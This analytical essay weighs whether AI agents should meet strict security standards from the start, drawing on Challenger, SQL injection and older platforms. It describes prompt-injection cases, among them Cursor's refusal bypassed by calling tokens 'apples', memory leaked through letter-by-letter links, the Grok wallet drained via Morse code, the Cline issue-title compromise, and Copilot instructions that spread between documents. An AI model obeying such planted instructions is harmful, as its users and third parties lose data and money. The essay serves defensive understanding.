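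The example also assumes that users bear all the losses. Suppose a shared failure also costs other people $8,000 per user, because the agent leaks messages that friends and clients have sent. If the yearly chance of such a failure is 2 percent, the average user still comes out $60 ahead each year and has no financial reason to stop using the agent. With other people's losses included, however, the agent costs society a net $100 a year per user.

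### Who is missing from the record

Histories of computing mostly describe platforms that succeeded, such as Windows, the web and Android, which all survived their early weaknesses. A service that closed after a disastrous theft, or that people never trusted enough to try, leaves much less evidence. These histories can therefore understate the lasting harm that early weaknesses do. Anyone estimating the risk of releasing an insecure platform would need to count the failures too.

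This bias can also make strict security look worse than it is. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system for lack of a market, and SET, the stricter rival of SSL, proved too expensive. But both competed with cheaper, less secure alternatives, so we can't tell from these cases what would have happened if every maker had faced the same requirement. Similarly, if Windows 95 had kept programs apart, it might have had fewer programs and fewer viruses, and nobody knows whether its users would have been better off.

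Odlyzko's main evidence is that the world as a whole prospered, but average prosperity can rise while some people suffer badly. The British bank customers whose complaints nobody believed had no say in how their banks designed cash machines, and the owners of the websites that Mirai knocked offline had not bought the cameras used to attack them. GregW, a reader of Schneier's post, objected that Odlyzko had neglected losses that fall on the public when companies could prevent them with modest spending. He asked only that makers avoid "gross incompetence" where buyers can't judge a product for themselves.

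An AI agent that reads its user's email can leak messages from friends and clients. The user chose the agent and can stop using it, but the friends and clients didn't choose it and may never find out about the leak.

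## Does history support stricter standards for AI systems from the start?

People who want AI companies to meet stricter standards now also argue from history. One of their main examples comes from spaceflight.

### How NASA got used to a dangerous flaw

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F that morning.

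The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. The seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and NASA came to accept this in roughly four steps:

1. Engineers found damage they had not expected and worked out a cause.
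2. They made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty.
3. The next shuttle returned safely, sometimes with less damage or none, so the repair seemed to have worked.
4. NASA treated the remaining damage as an acceptable risk, and later reviews built on that judgement.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the expected standard as normal while believing they are acting responsibly. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes two conditions that made it worse. NASA had to keep to its launch schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress, and senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious a problem was. NASA changed many of its procedures after 1986, but it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 in much the same way, after growing used to foam breaking off the fuel tank.

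### Mistaking luck for safety

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay of the same title by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that AI companies are repeating NASA's mistake. A language model doesn't reliably follow its instructions, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies increasingly let its output trigger actions that matter. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax further, and some stop having a person check the agent's work. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

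A little arithmetic shows how weak a clean record can be as evidence. Suppose each flight, or each attack on an agent, has the same chance p of ending badly. The chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If we rule out only those values of p that would make the record less than 5 percent likely, the largest value left is:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

The next table applies this to the shuttle and to two tests of AI agents that Willison describes in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. In the first, Anthropic hired a firm to attack its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret.

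| Record | Tries without a failure | Highest failure rate it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights before Challenger | 24 | 12% |
| Attacks on Claude Code, 2026 | 720 | 0.4% |
| Emails to Irarrázaval's assistant, 2026 | 6,000 | 0.05% |

These limits apply only if conditions stay the same. The seals were more dangerous on a cold day than the average flight suggested, and an AI agent is in more danger from a skilled attacker than from the people who happened to take part in a test. In August 2026, weeks after the Claude Code test, Rehberger reported an attack on the same product that worked 80 percent of the time. He got the agent to unpack an archive and run a harmless-looking program, which then loaded a malicious file from the archive. The attack compromised the user's computer, though one of Willison's readers pointed out that it wasn't strictly prompt injection, because the agent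 never obeyed an instruction from the attacker's website.

OpenAI and Google say openly that they don't expect to solve prompt injection, but they could still be deceiving themselves about how serious it is. According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the problems with the shuttle's seals and foam, but they were wrong about how serious those problems were.

A better objection is that removing a human check doesn't always make a system less safe. Claude Code's "auto mode" lets a second AI model approve the agent's actions instead of the user. Before making this the default for most customers in August 2026, Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with the agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests. Only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it, and Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of such commands. The developers behaved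 much like Android users who accept permissions without reading them. Anthropic was studying its own product, and missing 11 percent of dangerous commands is a lot for a tool that people leave running, but the study is good evidence that asking the user is a poor safeguard.

Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes an economic loss big enough to make headlines. He predicted "a challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, and wrote in August that he would love to be wrong. Older platforms give him some support, since Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall only after the Blaster worm had infected millions of PCs. However, OpenAI released an optional protection for ChatGPT in June 2026 although no such disaster had happened.

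### The forecast of another wave

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection. By his account, SQL injection did the most harm around 2010, about 12 years after its discovery, because databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. Developers are now on the way to building generative AI into most applications. If they don't design for prompt injection, he writes, "a similar wave of breaches may follow".

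On this view, we should expect little damage at first, because the damage depends on how many vulnerable applications are in use. The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Four years after the *Phrack* article on SQL injection, OWASP had not yet published its first Top Ten, and the worst years of SQL injection came later.

The forecast is conditional and may not come true, partly because a few companies supply most of the models. An improvement in one model can therefore protect thousands of applications at once, whereas each website owner had to repair SQL injection separately. But a better model can't help much if a developer gives it unnecessary powers.

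A July 2026 demonstration hints at how a wave of attacks could spread. The researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document. When somebody used that document as source material, Microsoft's Copilot could follow the instructions and copy them into the new document, where the next reader's Copilot could encounter them. The MySpace worm of 2005 spread from profile to profile in a similar way. According to Willison, Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before publication and still had no fix for the whole class of attack. There is no sign that criminals have used this technique.

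### The cost of repairing a platform late

A platform maker can easily change a weak design before anyone depends on it. After that, the change breaks existing software, as Netscape's restrictions on scripts and the 2004 Windows update did. On the older platforms, such changes took between seven and 25 years to become common practice.

Something like this may already have happened with AI agents. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT makes it much harder for an attacker to extract a user's data by restricting network requests, but it doesn't stop a hidden instruction from affecting an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful, and recommended it to people at higher risk. Microsoft left the Windows XP firewall off for a similar reason. Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode, and pointed out that its existence implies that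 ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably protect users against a determined attacker.

The older cases don't all support stricter standards from the start, though. Encrypting every website would have cost far more in 1995 than it did after 2015, when certificates became free, but waiting left people exposed for two decades. Most of the cost of SQL injection also came from breaches that happened before framework makers built in the remedy.

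AI companies can also withdraw a feature from all their customers in a day. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how to make Claude leak what it remembered about a user. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so an attacker couldn't just tell it to add the user's name to a web address. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had opened. Paul built a site with a link for every letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the letters of the name, one page at a time. The site's records then showed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting Claude follow such links.

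Fixing security problems late is therefore a bigger concern for agents that businesses have built into their own systems than for a feature that one company controls.

### Waiting for a remedy that may not come

In the 1990s, a developer who left a website open to SQL injection was delaying a fix that already existed. In August 2025 Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, that nobody knew how to defend against prompt injection and that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He added that most people developing the technology seemed to be pretending the problem didn't exist.

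Part of this is out of date, as OpenAI and Google have since publicly acknowledged the problem. Schneier's claim about "zero" systems was also too sweeping for narrow agents, since CaMeL and similar designs can stop many attacks by fixing the agent's plan in advance. But the central point still holds for general-purpose agents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel says that the problem remains fundamentally unsolved and that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them.

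It makes little sense to fine a company for failing to apply a remedy that doesn't exist. Critics reply that the company can still decide where to use the technology. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

In the same month as Schneier's statement, several speakers at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, said AI had taken them back to the 1990s. *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (SC Media, 2025) describes their talks, which covered two quite different problems.

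Nathan Hamiel and Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security found ordinary flaws in AI coding tools. One tool, CodeRabbit, ran other programs on code that strangers had submitted, and the researchers used this to steal CodeRabbit's secret keys. CodeRabbit has fixed the flaw. Amiet blamed many of the problems on developers' lack of security knowledge. Engineers have known for decades how to prevent such mistakes, so there is little excuse for tolerating them.

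Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity talked about tricking the models themselves. His colleague Marina Simakov asked Cursor, an AI coding tool, to find all the secret access keys in a project, and it refused. She then asked it to find "apples", which she defined as any text beginning with "eyj", the usual start of a common login token. Cursor complied. After a different attack, Microsoft blocked the prompts Zenity had used, but Bargury said an attacker could just reword them. He called such protections "soft" and recommended hard boundaries, meaning limits that software enforces regardless of the model's output.

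Bargury said "It's the '90s all over again", but the comparison makes his half of the problem look easier than it is, because a complete remedy for SQL injection was already available in 1998. Everyone on the conference stage was a researcher, so their attacks prove that a weakness exists but not that criminals will find it worth using.

### Real losses up to December 2026

Few criminals had caused confirmed losses by attacking AI agents. The three cases below are the best documented.

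**Cline.** Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the account of Cline, which makes a coding agent:

1. In December 2025 the company set up Claude to sort incoming bug reports and let it run commands. Anyone on the internet could file a report.
2. On 1 January the researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline that instructions in a report's title could make Claude run an attacker's code. From there, the attacker could reach the credentials Cline used to publish updates.
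3. Nobody at Cline dealt with the warning until Khan published it on 9 February. The company then removed the feature within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential.
4. On 17 February somebody used the remaining credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent.

The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data, but the attacker could have installed something much worse. Cline ignored a private warning for 39 days and acted within half an hour of a public one, which supports Willison's worry, at least for small companies.

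Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, automatically creates a wallet for any account on the social network X that interacts with it, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, had one. In May 2026 an attacker sent Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked large transfers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the attacker then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankr's bot. The message was an order to transfer three billion units of a currency called DRB, and the bot carried it out.

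The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at between $150,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80 percent of the money was returned, though a group representing the currency's holders says the attacker offered it only after he had been identified. An earlier version of Bankr's bot had ignored all messages from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the company lost that protection when it rewrote the software.

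Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, hackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026). They asked the chatbot to link somebody else's account to a new email address, and it sent a password reset link there without checking who owned the address. Meta says 20,225 is an upper limit because some of the requests may have been genuine, and it blames a fault in the software around the chatbot. Willison thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, since nobody had to trick the model. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* points out that these actions had previously required a person, so Meta had removed a check before it had a working replacement.

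Other reports describe attempts with no known victims. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that some websites contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on their users' computers, which Google thought unlikely to work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools aimed at AI agents by August.

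Demonstrations by researchers are much more common. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four in about ten days of July. In one, the firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could fake a mouse click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email. Crimes in which the attacker, rather than the victim, uses the agent are a separate category. Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first such data breach in September, according to *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026).

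Confirmed losses from attacks on AI systems are small compared with losses from older kinds of flaws. Clop may have made $100 million from a single SQL injection flaw, hundreds of times the value of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet. So far, this supports the prediction that attackers would be slow to target AI systems.

The record probably misses some cases. A leak through an agent can look like the agent's normal work, so the victim may never notice it, and Meta doesn't know what the hackers looked at. The bigger lesson from these cases may be how easily the companies could have prevented them, even without a model that resists prompt injection. Cline could have stopped an agent from running commands while it read strangers' messages, Bankr could have kept a rule it already had, and Meta could have checked an email address.

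### Limits in place of a ban

Strict limits would make AI systems complete fewer tasks even when nobody attacks them, though estimates of the loss differ. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent without protection, a loss of about a twelfth. *AttriGuard*, which presents a rival defence, reports a loss of about a third in its own tests.

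The web also outgrew some pessimistic security advice. In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center advised the most cautious users to turn off scripting. If everyone had done so, today's online maps and web-based email would not exist. In a University of Washington announcement, Franziska Roesner, who helped lead the study of seven AI browsers, recalls that just visiting a bad website in the 1990s could expose a user to an attack, and says that people can now safely visit almost any site.

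But Roesner argues for caution from this history, because browsers became safe only after 30 years of work on the same-origin policy and other limits. Her colleague David Kohlbrenner says that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", though they may be in time. Microsoft helped fund their research, and its browser was one of the three that kept sites apart, but the tests are simple enough for others to repeat.

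Few critics want to ban AI agents altogether. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining the abilities to see private data, read text that an attacker could have written, and send information out. An agent with all three can be tricked into stealing its user's data, but removing any one of them prevents that theft. Fogel calls this a helpful rule of thumb but not a complete defence, because researchers have successfully used other attacks against agents with only two of the abilities. For instance, an assistant that can't send anything out could still give its user a false bank account number.

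The table applies what the two sides have written to some common uses. Neither side has published such a list, so some entries are inferences.

| Use | Critics | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot without tools summarises a document | Allow | Allow |
| An assistant reads email but can't send anything out | Allow | Allow |
| A coding agent works in a sealed environment that contains no passwords | Allow | Allow |
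| A coding agent works on the developer's own computer with open internet access | Refuse | Allow, with a second model checking its actions |
| A browser agent uses the accounts its user is logged in to | Refuse | Allow, if it asks before important steps |
| A support bot changes who controls an account | Refuse | Allow only with fixed checks outside the model |

Both sides accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and both want software outside it to limit the damage. They disagree mainly about the default settings. OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode to people who think they need it. Someone who wants agents to be secure by default would turn it on for everyone and let users switch it off.

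Some companies have begun to set their own limits on outside agents. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America are restricting automated agents' access to accounts, and that many banks give certain AI tools read-only access. One senior bank official said banks have trouble telling agents authorised by the customer from rogue ones. Read-only access helps protect the customer's money even when a bank can't tell them apart, but a hijacked agent could still reveal what the customer earns and spends.
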